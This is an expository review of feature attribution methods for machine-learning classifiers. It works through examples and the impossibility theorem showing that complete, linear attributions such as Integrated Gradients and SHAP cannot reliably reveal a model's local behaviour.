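# Feature attribution in classifiers: how results depend on the explanatory task and the evaluation criterion

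## What an attribution score measures, and the two rankings at issue

A feature attribution method explains a trained machine-learning model's output for one input by giving each part of the input a number, the attribution score, as a measure of how much that part contributed to the output. The parts are usually pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or entries on a loan application form. People typically use these scores to debug a model, to find out whether a diagnostic model relies on a watermark on the X-ray, or to tell a loan applicant what would change the decision. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and two methods applied to the same prediction often rank the features differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as how a method replaces a missing feature.

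Most of the evidence concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several classes. A classifier computes a score for every class, and the analyst picks one to explain, usually the highest. We write this score as f(x), where x = (x1, …, xp) lists the p features of the input. The analyst also chooses whether f is a probability or the raw score behind it (the logit), and what counts as a feature, for example a single pixel or a larger patch. Attribution scores for pixels are not comparable with those for patches. After these choices, there is one number to explain, which the model computes in a single pass. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats this as the simple case, and adds that even here attribution is sensitive to the explanatory task and the evaluation criterion.

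Saying that a feature contributed something requires a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input x′ that represents the absence of the features. They argue that people also assign blame by imagining that the cause was absent. They suggest using a black image as the baseline for an object recogniser, and a row of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation for a text model. Other methods compare the input with a distribution of baselines, often the training data, and some use no baseline.

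### The methods

Seven methods recur in the evidence. Below, φj is the attribution score of feature j.

- Gradient: φj = ∂f/∂xj at the point x, the rate at which the output changes as feature j starts to move. Image researchers often plot its absolute value and call the picture a saliency map.
- SmoothGrad: φj = E[∂f/∂xj (x + ε)], the average gradient over copies of the input with random noise ε added. *SmoothGrad* (2017) presents it as a way to clean up saliency maps, and applies the same averaging on top of other gradient-based methods.
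- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*: sample points around x, record the model's output at each, and fit a simple linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the scores.
- Integrated Gradients: φj = (xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. This is the average gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, times the distance that feature j travels.
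- SHAP: start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. The score φj is the change in output at the moment feature j switches, averaged over all possible orders and usually over many baselines. The rule comes from the Shapley value, a 1953 scheme for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players.
- Guided Backprop: compute the gradient backwards through the network, but at each ReLU (a unit that outputs max(0, z)) also discard negative signals.
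- Grad-CAM: take the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose channels are coarse grids A¹, A², … laid over the image. Weight each grid by αk, the average gradient of the class score over it, and draw ReLU(Σk αk·Aᵏ) as a heat map. The scores belong to regions of the image, which the method then stretches to full size.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, divide most feature attribution methods into two groups. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME describe the model's behaviour near x. Integrated Gradients and SHAP also depend on its behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from x.

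The baseline methods have a property called completeness, which in its simplest form reads

φ1 + φ2 + … + φp = f(x) − f(x′).

With a distribution of baselines, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). Completeness gives the scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the output difference, and a negative score subtracts from that difference. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM do not guarantee completeness. Integrated Gradients does, but under stricter conditions than Sundararajan and colleagues stated. They required only that the function be differentiable almost everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that later work showed this to be insufficient in general, and they give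 stricter conditions, for example that f be continuously differentiable everywhere.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Take f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley rule gives each feature one half, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0 and whichever is changed second gets the credit. Both attributions satisfy completeness and use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, discuss this example and concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

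### A worked example

A function of two features is enough to show how an order can reverse without anyone making a mistake. Let

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2,

with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The first term is the example with which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation: the output climbs with x1 until x1 reaches 1, and is flat from there on. The second term adds a feature with a weaker but steady effect.

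At (2, 1) the function is flat in x1 and has slope 0.5 in x2, so the gradient is (0, 0.5). Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's average slope along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) by the change in that input. On this line, x1 = 2α and x2 = α. The slope in x1 is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Since x1 changes by 2, its score is 1. The slope in x2 is 0.5 throughout and x2 changes by 1, so its score is 0.5. The scores add up to 1.5, which equals f(2, 1) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires.

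We can test each feature's effect on the function directly by changing the feature slightly or by removing it. Lowering x1 from 2 to 1.9 leaves the output unchanged, while lowering x2 from 1 to 0.9 reduces it by 0.05. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, removing x1 reduces the output by 1 and removing x2 reduces it by 0.5.

| At the input (2, 1) | x1 | x2 | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
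| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | x2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | x1 |
| Output lost when the feature falls by 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | x2 |
| Output lost when the feature falls to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | x1 |

Both methods calculate their scores correctly, but which one does better depends on the test. If the test slightly changes the feature each method ranks first, the gradient does better, because its top feature affects the output and Integrated Gradients' top feature does not. If the test instead sets each method's top feature to 0, Integrated Gradients does better, because the output drops by 1, compared with 0.5 for the gradient.

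The two sets of scores have different units. A gradient is output per unit of feature, while an Integrated Gradients score is an amount of output. Dividing each Integrated Gradients score by the distance between that feature's baseline and input values gives an average slope of 0.5 for both features. So x1 ranks first under Integrated Gradients partly because its input value is further from its baseline.

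Each of the other methods produces one of these two rankings. SHAP with the same single baseline also gives (1, 0.5), because the features do not interact and the order of switching makes no difference. Guided Backprop gives (0, 0.5) if the network writes the first term as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1), since that ReLU is off at x1 = 2 and passes back no gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the plain gradient has the same flaw. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 gives about (0.16, 0.5), because about one noisy copy in six falls below the kink at x1 = 1. More noise raises the score for x1, but never to 0.5, so x2 still ranks first.

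Changing the baseline can undo the result even when the method stays the same. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x1 goes from 1 to 2, a range over which it has no effect on the output, so Integrated Gradients returns (0, 0.5), the same values as the gradient. The input is now being compared with one in which x1 already contributes as much as it can. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), and each attribution is correct for its own baseline.

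### Two rankings, and what moves them

Two rankings changed in the example. The feature ranking orders the input features by attribution score, for one input and one method. The method ranking orders the attribution methods by their results on some test, generally averaged over many inputs. Papers on "disagreement" may be about either ranking, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

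The ranking of attribution methods can change even when each method's ranking of features stays the same. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three methods on a classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. Their perturbation tests alter words according to the attribution scores and record how the predicted probability changes. When they deleted the top-scoring words, leave-one-out, which scores a word by deleting it, came first. When they replaced those words with plausible substitutes, Marg, which scores a word by averaging over plausible substitutes, came first. HEDGE came first in neither test, but it did when the researchers replaced the low-scoring words with padding, which is how HEDGE computes its own scores. Some of the margins are small (0.391 against 0.378 in one replacement test), and the results come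 from one model and one dataset. Still, each method came first in the test that resembles its own way of scoring words, so chance is a poor explanation. Ju and colleagues conclude that a perturbation test is itself an attribution method, and that running one measures how similar two attribution methods are.

The explanatory question is what the user wants to learn from the scores, while the evaluation criterion is the test or metric by which someone judges the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues define two common explanatory questions precisely. In recourse, a user such as a loan applicant deciding what to change asks whether the output is higher on average when a feature goes up within some range than when it goes down. In the search for spurious features, such as the watermark on the X-ray, the user asks whether the output changes at all when the feature varies. Both questions are about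 f near x, and running the model on altered inputs would answer them. Ideally the evaluation criterion expresses the user's question in measurable form, but a researcher may have picked it because it is easy to compute or because earlier papers used it.

Some questions are about the world rather than the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model trained to predict death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A negative attribution score for asthma would be correct about the model, but it would be a dangerous mistake to conclude that asthma itself lowers the risk and send those patients home.

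### Judging an explanation against an aim

Lipton's paper mostly criticizes researchers for claiming that their models were interpretable without saying what they meant. He found that they had several different motives for seeking interpretability: trust, causal insight, transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. A method that serves one of these may do nothing for another. For explanations computed after training, which include every attribution method above, he concludes that researchers "ought to fix a clear objective" and then show that the explanation achieves it.

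*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) applies the same demand to evaluation, and its first guideline is "Be explicit in what you evaluate." The paper distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. It illustrates the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because a silly-looking explanation would warn them not to trust a bad prediction. But the explanations would be worthless as an account of the model, because the highlighted text has nothing to do with how the model arrived at its output.

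Jacovi and Goldberg also admit that faithfulness has no consistent formal definition, and that each research group tends to test whichever aspect it has in mind. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it must lose information, and a critic will always be able to find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for given models, tasks and inputs than whether it is faithful outright.

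Sundararajan and colleagues judged attribution methods by their mathematical properties because no empirical test they could think of would distinguish a bad method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of tampering with the input. They wrote down axioms that any method should satisfy and looked for one that did. The axioms rule out the plain gradient, which gives x1 no credit in the saturation example although the output differs from the baseline's. This is a fault only for someone who wants a comparison with the baseline. The gradient's zero is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what a slightly higher x1 would do.

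Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right when nobody has said what the scores are for, but stating their purpose often settles the question. In the worked example, evaluating f three times answers the removal question and shows that the gradient's order is wrong for that question. A general theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also assumes a stated purpose, since it concerns what a user can infer from the scores about a specified behaviour of the model.

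### Instability is a different problem

Scores can also vary when the question stays the same. LIME draws its sample points at random, so two runs on the same input with the same settings give somewhat different coefficients, and features with similar scores may swap ranks. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation. This variation is estimation error, and drawing more samples reduces it.

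Software introduces error into Integrated Gradients by replacing the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. In the worked example, five evenly spaced points ending at the input give x1 a score of 0.8 instead of 1. A single point, the input itself, gives x1 a score of 0, so x2 ranks first. This matches the gradient's ranking, but here it is a mistake because the analyst asked for a comparison with (0, 0) and did not get one. Checking completeness reveals the error, since the five-point scores add up to 1.3 instead of 1.5.

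Sarpong and Commey propose a short routine for telling the two situations apart. Researchers first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. They next compare the methods' baselines and treatment of missing features, then measure each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. Two methods substantively disagree only if they still differ after all these steps.

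Changes in scores between neighbouring inputs are harder to classify. Many researchers treat very different scores for two similar inputs with the same predicted class as a sign of unreliability, and Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. Ju and colleagues object that the model may have processed the two inputs differently. The shared class is weak evidence that it processed them the same way, since in a two-class task even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. The worked example supports their objection. The gradient is (1, 0.5) at (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5) at (1.1, 1). The inputs are close and the outputs, 1.4 and 1.5, are nearly equal, but the top-ranked feature changes from the first to the second. The gradient is exact at both points, and the ranking changes because the function has a kink between them.

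## A proof that one set of scores cannot answer every question

In the worked example, evaluating the function directly answered each question. Users of attribution methods often skip that step and infer the answer from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proved a limit on such inferences for methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. If the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, no rule for interpreting these scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the input.

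### Three functions with the same score

The simplest case has one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), since no other feature can account for part of the difference. The following three functions all get a score of 1, even though they have different shapes between 0 and 1. The line is f(z) = z. The peak rises as 3z until z = 0.5, then falls as 2 − z. The plateau is min(2z, 1), which levels off at z = 0.5.

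| Function | Score at the input | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 | Near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | rises |
| Peak | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | falls |
| Plateau | 1 | 1 | 1 | flat |

For the peak, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second, which gives 1. The slope at the input cannot be recovered from this average. SHAP also gives 1, because there is only one feature to switch from 0 to 1.

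A network with only two ReLU units can compute any of these three functions. The peak is 3·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − 0.5), and the plateau has the same form with weights 2 and −2.

With more than one feature, the ranking can be as misleading as the individual scores. For example, let f(x1, x2) = min(20·x1, 10) + 5·min(x2, 1 − x2), with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give x1 a score of 10 and x2 a score of 0. Near the input, however, x1 has no effect, while raising x2 lowers the output at a rate of 5. Someone who wanted to change the output slightly would therefore choose the wrong feature by following the ranking.

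### What counts as random guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading the scores as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores φ for one input and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near that input, H0 and H1. For example, H0 might be that the output falls as a feature rises within a distance δ of its current value, and H1 that the output rises. A decision rule h turns the scores into a probability of answering H1. A rule that answers "rises" only when the feature's score is positive sets h to 1 for positive scores and 0 for the rest. A rule that tosses a fair coin sets h to one half for all scores.

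Two numbers grade the rule:

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ(f)) over all models f for which H1 is true

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) over all models f for which H0 is true

(strictly, the infimum in each case). Each is the probability of a correct answer in the least favourable case. A user who ignores the scores and answers H1 with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, and these add up to 1. This is random guessing in the paper's sense, and it includes giving the same answer every time. Theorem 3.3 states that for a complete and linear method, under two assumptions about the baseline and the models,

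sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every rule h.

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case values over models here, whereas for medical tests they are averages over patients, so a single model that the rule gets wrong is enough to lower them. Suppose the rule is that a positive score means "rises". The peak has a score of 1 but falls near the input, so the rule's specificity is 0. The upside-down peak has a score of −1 but rises near the input, so the sensitivity is also 0. This rule is the most natural way to read the scores, yet its sensitivity and specificity add up to 0, while those of a coin flip add up to 1. The rule may still be right for most models, but it comes with no guarantee.

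### The conditions and the proof

Linearity normally means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, write it as φ(x, f + λg) = φ(x, f) + λφ(x, g). The proof uses a consequence for additive models, which have the form g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gp(xp). Each feature's score should come from its own term and no other. Together with completeness, this gives

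φj = gj(xj) − E[gj(X′j)],

where X′ is a draw from the baseline distribution. If the baseline is a single point x′, the expectation is just gj(x′j). Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy this equation.

The theorem would be false without the requirement about separate terms. For example, a method for two features could give x1 its gradient and x2 whatever remains of f(x) − f(x′). This method is complete and respects weighted sums, but its score for x1 is the slope at the input. The theorem does not cover it because x2 receives credit or blame for terms in which it does not appear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau exclude such methods with a separate axiom, sensitivity (unrelated to the sensitivity of a test), under which a feature that never affects the output must score zero.

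One of the theorem's two assumptions is that, for each feature, the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This outside weight causes the wrong answers. Suppose the question concerns changes of up to 0.1 around the input of 1, and the analyst moves the baseline from 0 to 0.95. The scores become 0.05 for the line, −0.05 for the peak and 0 for the plateau, which gives the right answer for each. But the baseline is usually a black image or a sample of the training data, and either normally lies well outside such a neighbourhood.

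The other assumption is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, so a model's slope can change between the baseline and the input. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption. Linear models do not, and their scores are perfectly informative because each score is the coefficient times the distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance recovers the coefficient.

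Most of the proof is in Theorem 3.4, which shows that models with different behaviour near the input can receive identical scores. One feature is enough to see how to build them. Let N be the neighbourhood from x − δ to x + δ, and let g be any piecewise linear behaviour we want there, whether rising, falling or flat. Outside N, continue g at the value it has at the nearer edge. Then add t·d(z), where d(z) is the distance from z to N. This addition is zero inside N, so it leaves the behaviour there alone, but it changes the average output over the baseline. The score becomes

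φ = g(x) − E[g(X′)] − t·E[d(X′)].

Because the baseline has some weight outside N, E[d(X′)] is greater than zero. We can therefore produce any score s we like by choosing

t = (g(x) − E[g(X′)] − s) / E[d(X′)].

When N runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the baseline is 0 and the target score is 1, this recipe reproduces the three functions in the table for all z up to 1.5, with t = −1 for the line, −3 for the peak and −2 for the plateau. With several features, we build one such function for each and add them.

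The proof of Theorem 3.3 uses two models built to have the same scores. H0 is true for the first model, f0, and H1 is true for the second, f1. Because the rule h depends only on the scores, it outputs H1 with the same probability q for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

The target score s was arbitrary, so a larger score is no better evidence of how the model behaves locally. The construction produces both a rising model and a falling model for a score of 100, as it does for a score of 1. It can also fix the scores of all the features at once, so any feature ranking is compatible with any of these local behaviours.

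### Recourse and spurious features

Corollary 3.9 applies the result to recourse and to the search for spurious features. In the case of recourse, suppose a rejected applicant can move the feature by up to 0.1 either way from an input of 1. The line averages 1.05 above the input and 0.95 below it, so raising the feature helps the applicant. The peak averages 0.95 above the input and 1.05 below it, so an applicant who took the score of 1 as advice to raise the feature would lower their chances.

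For an auditor looking for spurious features, the paper's formal test compares a model whose output near the input is zero with one whose output there is at least some positive number ε. This is narrower than testing whether the output changes at all. The plateau and the line cover this case too. Subtracting 1 from the plateau makes it zero everywhere from 0.5 upwards, but its score is still 1 because f(x) and f(x′) change equally. The line is at least 0.5 over the same range and also has a score of 1.

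False reassurance is probably the worse mistake for an auditor. The function 2·min(z, 1 − z) is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so z gets a score of 0, even though the function falls at a rate of 2 near the input. If z measured the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray, an auditor could not conclude from that score that the model ignores the watermark.

Attributions can also fail at recourse for reasons unrelated to the theorem. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined credit decisions, including those of a logistic regression model on a dataset of home-equity loan applications. Of the applicants this model rejected, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature, but LIME and SHAP did not give these features higher scores. Only 22.7% of the SHAP explanations included any such feature.

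A logistic regression's output moves in only one direction as a feature increases, so it cannot have the hidden bends on which the theorem relies. The difficulty was that SHAP and LIME ignore which features an applicant can change, and by how much. For instance, a SHAP explanation might highlight the average age of the applicant's accounts. When *Feature Responsiveness Scores* tested a version of SHAP that accounts for feasible changes, the share rose only to 29.7%. Finding recourse is therefore harder than finding the direction of a slope, and a method that got every slope right could still give useless advice.

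### A question that the gradient can answer

The gradient is linear but not complete, so Theorem 3.3 does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds where methods that are both complete and linear fail, provided that the question is local enough. It succeeds because a positive derivative at the input means, by definition, that the output rises for sufficiently small increases. The gradient at z = 1 is 1 for the line, −1 for the peak and 0 for the plateau, so it distinguishes all three.

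Shrinking the neighbourhood does not help Integrated Gradients or SHAP. The construction works for any δ above zero, and a smaller neighbourhood is only more certain to exclude the baseline. Both methods use the model's behaviour over a long distance, but the user asked about its behaviour near a single point. The rest of the path adds terms that can cancel the one the user needs, so these methods can do worse than one that looks only at that point.

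The proof chooses the neighbourhood after the function is known, but a user who has only the gradient doesn't know the function and so can't tell how small the neighbourhood must be. Consider f(z) = z − 0.02·sin(100(z − 1)), a straight line with a small ripple. Its gradient at z = 1 is −1, so the output falls as z increases, but only until z is about 0.01 above the input. Over a wider range, the output rises from about 0.89 at z = 0.9 to about 1.11 at z = 1.1. For a question about changes of 0.1, the gradient therefore has the wrong sign, while Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 gives about 1.01, which happens to have the right sign.

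A single radius can work for a whole class of models only if there is a limit on how quickly their slopes can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of the feature, a gradient of size s keeps its sign for a distance of at least s/β. For the rippled line, β is 200, which guarantees the sign for a distance of 0.005. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. Gradients carry no information about a model's predictions at other points if the model could be any differentiable function, but they carry some if both the slopes and the rate at which they change are bounded. The gradient's advantage in Bilodeau and colleagues is therefore that it gives the right answer within some neighbourhood, whose size the user may not know.

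A gradient of exactly zero is even harder to interpret. The function (z − 1)³ has zero slope at z = 1 but changes on both sides of that point, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the feature has no effect nearby, however small the neighborhood.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the least favourable models in a class, so "no better than random guessing" does not mean that a method is right half the time. It is reasonable to suspect that trained networks seldom resemble those models.

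Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this with an average-case result, Proposition 3.10. When the model is drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof leaves out a term for the mean of the baseline, so it holds only when the baseline has mean zero.) The quarter can be derived in a case with one feature. Suppose a function has slope a from the baseline at 0 to the halfway point, and slope b from there to beyond the input at 1. Draw a and b independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The score is (a + b)/2, and its sign differs from that of b, the slope at the input, only when a and b have opposite signs and a is larger in size. These conditions are independent and each holds half the time, so the sign is wrong a quarter of the time.

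In this example the sign is wrong 25% of the time, but the error rate depends on how much of the path the user's question covers. If b applies only to the last tenth of the path to the input, the sign is wrong about 46% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Training does not draw slopes at random, so neither figure predicts how often a real attribution will mislead. The paper also tests trained networks.

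The theorem also depends on how rich the model class is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any method which is complete, linear and sensitive in their sense gives nearly the same scores as the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, provided that the model is nearly linear and that a small change in the model produces only a small change in the scores. The discrepancy is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. So for a model that curves little between the baseline and the input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP do contain the local information. The theorem's counterexamples need a model that curves enough to reverse, near the input, its earlier behavior on the path.

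The theorem does not cover LIME, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop or Grad-CAM, because they do not guarantee completeness. Nor does it cover Integrated Gradients in the language models where that method loses completeness. Falling outside the theorem is not evidence that a method is good, since a method that returned random numbers would also fall outside it.

The theorem rules out a guaranteed inference from the scores to the model's local behaviour. It does not show that the axioms conflict. Completeness and linearity are compatible, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to give up. A user who accepted that reading might look for a better compromise among the axioms,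 when the remedy is to query the model more directly.

A more recent result does have the form that Sarpong and Commey describe. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (strongly correlated). "Complete" here describes a ranking and does not mean that scores add up. The proof starts from the fact that several models may fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. If one such model depends more on x1 and another more on x2, a ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about one of them. The problem that Bilodeau and colleagues describe does not require correlated features or a second trained model, and it remains even when a single model's scores are exact.

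### Uses that survive

The score of 1 for the peak is correct, because the output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline and the feature accounts for the whole difference. This is the quantity someone needs to explain why a prediction differs from a reference value. A doctor might ask how much of the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average patient's comes from blood pressure. If the model is additive, SHAP gives the blood-pressure term for this patient minus the average of that term over the baseline patients. If features interact, the analyst must also accept a convention for dividing their joint effect, which the theorem does not rule out. The theorem applies only if the doctor then concludes that lowering the patient's blood pressure would lower the prediction.

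Scores for many inputs can reveal more than scores for one. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an undated blog post, plots SHAP values against feature values for additive models and finds that they trace the model's own curves. The same approach exposes the peak, because with a baseline of 0 the score falls from 1.1 at z = 0.9 to 0.9 at z = 1.1, so the plot slopes downwards through the input. Computing scores at neighbouring inputs indirectly queries the model there. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying it directly when the user already knows the question.

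*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* also argues that a method that misleads in the worst case is still worth keeping if it does more good than harm overall. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ban SHAP because of the peak. But the post concedes that the balance of benefit and harm is hard to measure, because that would require a representative sample of real applications. It relies instead on its author's experience that different methods usually give a coherent picture.

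Günther and colleagues regard attributions as useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional misleading score may do little damage. They object to using attributions when the recipient needs a conclusion that is certain to hold, as in legal or safety-critical settings. This seems the right way to treat a worst-case theorem. A developer who follows a false lead loses a little time and can check the next one, but a rejected applicant may have no access to the model and no other evidence.

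Researchers also use SHAP to decide which features to discard. They average each feature's absolute scores over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that this can go wrong even if a feature's score is zero at every point in the data. Their example has two features and data that lie on a ring. SHAP combines the first feature of one data point with the second feature of another, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The model's outputs there can be chosen to make the first feature's score zero everywhere on the ring, although the model clearly depends on that feature.

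In this case, the analyst can fix the problem by shuffling each column of the data table independently before computing the scores and averaging them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of values the features can take separately, including those off the ring, the function does not depend on that feature anywhere in this larger region. They also extend the result to averages that are small but not zero. This does not contradict the theorem about single inputs. The function 2·min(z, 1 − z) scores 0 at z = 1 but 1 at z = 0.5, so looking at the whole range shows that the feature matters.

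### Methods designed around the theorem

Later researchers have mostly accepted the proof and tried to build methods that it does not apply to. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They keep linearity, drop completeness, and build scores from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In their introductory example with two features between 0 and 1, the score for x1 is the model's output averaged over all values of x2, with x1 held at its actual value.

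Giving up completeness in this way does not help answer the local question. If the model ignores x2 and applies the line, the peak or the plateau to x1, then this score is 1 at x1 = 1 in all three cases. The framework allows other starting scores, some of which may do better. But the example shows that a score can lose the local information even without completeness. This will happen with any score that depends on the model's output at the input but not on how the output changes around it.

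*Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a trainable attribution method for large models and cites the theorem as a main motivation for the method's design. The method does not require the scores of an input's tokens to add up to the prediction.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct reply. It scores the internal components of language models, such as attention heads and neurons, instead of input features. The method learns an order of components by gradient descent. At each step it keeps a randomly chosen number of the top-ranked components, replaces the others with their values from a different input, and adjusts the scores to reduce a loss the user specifies. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem does not apply to this method. First, only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them does not affect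 the result, and completeness has no meaningful sum to constrain. Second, and more important in their view, the method directly optimizes the task the user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for.

The argument about order is correct but establishes little. Converting scores into a ranking discards information, so if nobody can infer a model's local behaviour from its SHAP scores, nobody can infer it from the SHAP ranking either. The appeal to a chosen loss is stronger because it ties the scores to a stated question, but it also limits what the scores can be used for. Scores trained to find which components preserve a behaviour when the rest are replaced are evidence only about that replacement. To learn what happens when a component's activity increases slightly, a user would need to train on a different loss or test the change directly.

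## What extra assumptions make an attribution informative

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues allows the model to be almost any function. At the other extreme, a linear model's scores reveal everything about it. Most users are somewhere in between and may know, for instance, that the model is a decision tree with at most five levels. Günther and colleagues work out when such knowledge lets a user learn something from an explanation that the prediction did not reveal.

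### Ruling out models

In their framework, the user starts with a class F of functions that the model f could be. The prediction at an input x0 narrows this class to

F_predict = all g in F with g(x0) = f(x0),

and the explanation narrows it further to

F_explain = all g in F_predict with the same explanation at x0 as f.

Suppose the user knows that the model is a straight line in one feature and that its output at x0 = 1 is 2. The model could still be any line through that point. If the user also learns that the gradient is 3, only one line is possible, and the user can calculate the output for any other input. At z = 2, for example, the output is 5.

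An explanation can rule out functions and still be useless. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at x0 rules out only the trees that split exactly there. On any finite set of other inputs, the remaining trees can still make every combination of predictions that the full set of trees could, so the user has learned nothing about how the model treats those inputs.

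Günther and colleagues therefore define an informative explanation by what it implies for other inputs. The functions in F_predict can produce various patterns of outputs on n inputs drawn at random from the data distribution. An explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is some chance that it excludes at least one of these patterns.

Informativeness is a weak requirement. An informative explanation may exclude only one odd pattern on a rare sample, and Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. An uninformative explanation supports no certain conclusion about the model's other predictions. An explanation can also be uninformative because the user already knows what it would show. For example, if the user is certain that the model is linear with a slope of 1 in every feature, the gradient adds nothing.

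### Rich and simple models

The main results come in pairs, one for a rich class of models and one for a simpler class. They cover gradients, SHAP, and two kinds of explanation that do not score features: anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original input. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different label from the original.

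| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes | differentiable, with limits on its slopes and on how fast they change |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
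| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

Limiting only the slopes doesn't make the gradient informative, because a function can bend sharply within a tiny interval around x0 and then return to its original values. This changes the gradient at x0 without changing the outputs at the sampled inputs. Limiting how fast the slope can change forces the bend to have some minimum width, so random inputs sometimes land in it. Even for linear functions, the gradient stops being informative if we allow wiggles of some tiny height on top of them.

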